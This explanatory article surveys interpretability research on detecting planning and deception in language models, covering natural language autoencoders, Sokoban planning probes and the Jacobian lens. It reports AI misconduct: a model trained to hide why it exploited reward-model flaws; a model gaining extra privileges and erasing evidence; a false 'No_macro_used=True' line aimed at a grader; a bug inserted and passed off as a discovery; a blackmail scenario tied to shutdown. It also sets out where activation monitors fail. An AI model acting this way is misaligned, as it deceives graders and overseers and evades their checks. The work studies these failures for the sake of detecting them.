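The same paper tests whether NLAs help uncover a model's motive. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal why.

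An AI agent then had to find the cause. To succeed, it had to establish that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, by talking to the model and reading descriptions of its activations. NLAs also improved the results of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

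The NLA had an advantage over the SAE in this comparison because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the invented study, while the SAE was trained only on generic text. Auditors of a real model could also start from a copy of it. However, NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, a simple search usually found the answer and the NLA added nothing.

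Anthropic has since used NLAs to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That motive is much harder to verify than the clean-up itself, which was visible in the model's actions.

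### Tests with known answers

Experimenters can test an NLA against a hidden fact they already know. One such test uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs built for the original models, unchanged, to twelve of these altered models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for most of their models by describing the difference between the altered and original activations. These results are encouraging, but a verbalizer might also infer a secret word such as "moon" from traces of the hints.

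Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal facts a model had picked up but couldn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information the model cannot readily state. The test would be less informative for Claude Opus 4.8, which inferred all three much better from the text alone.

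A harder test measured whether NLA descriptions reveal what caused a model's answer. The experimenters gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a mark always indicated the right option until the last question, where it indicated a wrong one. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from an NLA description whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. The judge's score stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and changes to the method didn't raise it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. But Oldfield and colleagues trained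 monitors that did detect the influence of hints, though in larger models and with access to the whole conversation. The information may therefore exist outside the single activation that a standard NLA reads.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. A short final phase of this training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague. With more of the standard training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction continued to improve. This is probably because a description has limited space, and the details that best rebuild an activation are not always the ones an auditor needs.

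## Telling whether a concept is used in a plan

An accurate description of an activation doesn't establish whether the model is planning. The most complete demonstration of planning inside a network comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025). In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent that had learned a puzzle game without the explicit model of its world that planning systems such as MuZero use. To count as planning, the agent must form sequences of possible future actions and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and these plans must influence how it acts.

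### Plans on a game board

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Some mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner, are permanent. The agent had learned from 250 million moves. Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so the experimenters knew where to look for anything the network represented about a particular square.

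The experimenters guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts. For each square, one concept is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both have the classes up, down, left, right and never. Because the concepts concern the future, the experimenters could label the squares only after a game ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe given only one square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than a probe given the raw board.

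The raw-board probes were a weak baseline because their input was only one square or a patch of nine, which is hardly enough to work out a route across the board. Still, the comparison shows that at each square, the network had already combined information from elsewhere on the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

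The evidence that the agent evaluates these routes consists mostly of examples. In one, it first represented a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was impossible. The experimenters also made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. With each round, the decoded plan tended to match the agent's later moves more closely. A plan that better predicts the agent's moves isn't necessarily a better plan, but the agent also solved more levels with the extra time.

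To test whether the plans guided the agent, the experimenters changed them. They added the probe's vector $w_k$ for a class $k$ to the network's numbers $g$ for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The experimenters built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way, so merely confusing it didn't count. The table gives the success rates, with random vectors of similar length as the control.

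| What the experimenters tried to change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied between the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the controls are imprecise. But the probe vectors did better than the random ones in every layer, and after some interventions the probes also decoded a different plan. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the two concepts to decide where to go.

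The concepts also emerged during training together with planning-like behaviour. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The agent benefited reliably from extra time only once its last layer represented the two concepts well. This would be weak evidence on its own, because many abilities improve together during training.

The study worked partly because the researchers understood the game well enough to guess the right concepts, and because the network's layout matched the board's. Researchers studying language models have neither of these advantages.

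### A rhyme chosen in advance

Planning helps a language model write verse, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of its own line.

The team then edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a steering vector. They added it to the model's activation $h$ at the line break only, with a strength $\alpha$:

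$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

This worked about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. But a vector derived from text about mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned the line.

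### The wrong tool result and the forbidden macro

A plan to deceive may leave no trace in the output, unlike a planned rhyme, which anyone can check in the finished poem. In one of the team's tests, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. According to the system prompt, users couldn't see the tool's output, but the model was to report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

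The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual SAE features contribute to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

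The graph matters more here than the timing, because the NLA could have missed an earlier plan to deceive.

A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview looks much more suspicious. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. The line itself is also suspicious, because it is false and seems to have no purpose except to influence whoever checks the script. To show that reasoning about a grader produced the line, experimenters would have to change that reasoning and see whether the line disappeared.

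The team ran this kind of test in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions described Opus as weighing odd and even answers. The team edited descriptions from the end of the formula to mention a penalty instead of a reward, then steered the model with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers.

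This experiment comes closer than the rhyme to showing that the model evaluates actions by their consequences. The edit changed the model's prediction of what would follow from an even number, without supplying the new answer, and the model's choice changed accordingly. However, choosing one number is a very short plan.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for interpreting an activation by its typical effect on the model's output (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

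Suppose someone changes an activation slightly at one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many token positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

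Here $t$ is the token where the change occurs and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result and apply $W_U$, the matrix with which the model itself turns final activations into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The words with the highest scores form the readout. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The lens needs neither the labelled examples that a probe requires nor the second model that an NLA uses to write descriptions.

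Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from the demands of one particular context. But it also means that a high score doesn't show what the concept is doing in the current conversation. To find out, the researchers swap two words' directions. If the columns of $V$ are the two directions and $c$ contains the amount of each in the activation, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

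where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 and 5, and the rest of it would stay the same.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

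The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the answer "8", and swapping it would then only replace one answer with another. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect a median of about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the step before it computed the answer.

The researchers also obtained vectors for the unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each vector into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the lens directions for the concept.

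The lens also gives better evidence of planning in verse. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout contained "fight", and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it. This fits two of the three conditions for planning, but it doesn't show that the model compared possible rhymes by their consequences.

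In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version of this removal cut accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unspoken step, but barely changed it on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working. Plans that require several unspoken steps may therefore depend on these directions, while more automatic behaviour may not.

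A concept that appears in the lens may play no part in the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and several tasks that depended on the language of each passage. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for every task. Swapping it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

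### Objections and a reproduction

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced its core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

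Nanda also considered whether a model might answer the two-step questions without taking the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and get Paris without first identifying France. Swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should then work about equally well in the same layers. This didn't happen in Anthropic's experiments, but it did for some of the prompts Nanda tried on Qwen. He still thinks it's unlikely that the model skips the intermediate step, but his result suggests that each new model needs its own check.

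His most important reservation about using the lens to detect plans is that it finds variables but not algorithms. It can show that a model has stored "spider" and "eight", but not how the model got from one to the other.

The paper estimates that about 25 lens directions are active at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work, suspect that many of these directions describe aspects of a single object or scene. If so, a readout with several alarming words may reflect one impression of a situation rather than the successive steps of a plan.

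### From active concepts to a dangerous plan

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readouts as the model read emails about an executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it read that the same executive intended to shut it down. Just before it began its reply, the readouts included "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Almost any monitor would flag these words, but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario.

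To infer from such a readout that the model is planning blackmail, one has to accept five premises:

1. The model represents the concepts in the readout.
2. It is using them in its current task.
3. They describe actions that the model itself might take.
4. It is evaluating those actions by their predicted consequences, and the evaluation is guiding what it does.
5. The actions would cause harm.

The first premise can fail because the reading is wrong. NLAs confabulate, and the lens sometimes produces words that its developers can't interpret. The second premise can fail because a concept may be present without affecting the task, as "Spanish" was when the model continued the passage. Swapping or removing a concept is a direct test, but it shows only whether the concept affects the behaviour the experimenters measure.

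Readouts are especially poor evidence for the third premise, because they don't show who is doing what to whom. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "poison", apparently because the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In another case, a model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks received an ordinary request for a credit-card number checker, and its readout also contained "fake" and "fraud", along with "secretly" and "trick". A monitor that looked only for "fake" and "fraud" couldn't distinguish a model that had detected a deception from one that might be preparing its own.

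A suspicious word in the readout can also come from the prompt. In another test, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything, so it can't have been a response to the error. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

The model that cheated on coding tasks is a difficult case for the fourth premise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, states that the model's "malicious goal was evident" in the lens readouts even when the model wasn't acting on it. But words about deception were already common in the readouts after the model trained on invented documents describing such cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. At that stage, the words may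 have reflected what it had read rather than a goal. Later training strengthened the signal, so the readouts are useful for deciding which models to investigate, but they don't show that the model was weighing a deceptive action when it received the request.

The blackmail test also shows that a model can represent a harmful option without choosing it. The researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", which had suggested that the model knew the scenario was artificial. The model then said so in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its suspicion of a test had helped to prevent blackmail. But in most of the other runs it still declined and gave ethical reasons. When "leverage" and "blackmail" appear in a readout, the model may therefore be considering blackmail and deciding against it.

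The inference is stronger when the model then acts in a way that fits the reading. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its plan, then "fake" at the verb "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception. The action confirms that the concept concerned the model's own conduct, but an experiment would still be needed to show that the concept influenced the decision. The fifth premise depends on facts outside the network. Inserting a bug is harmful if a user will believe the report, but it can be useful if the user has asked for a bug to test a detector.

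A harmless readout also doesn't establish that the model has no dangerous plan. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the lens. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the lens's directions, as continuing a Spanish passage did. A plan might also depend on an idea that no single token in the model's vocabulary names, in which case the lens might show only fragments of it or nothing recognisable.
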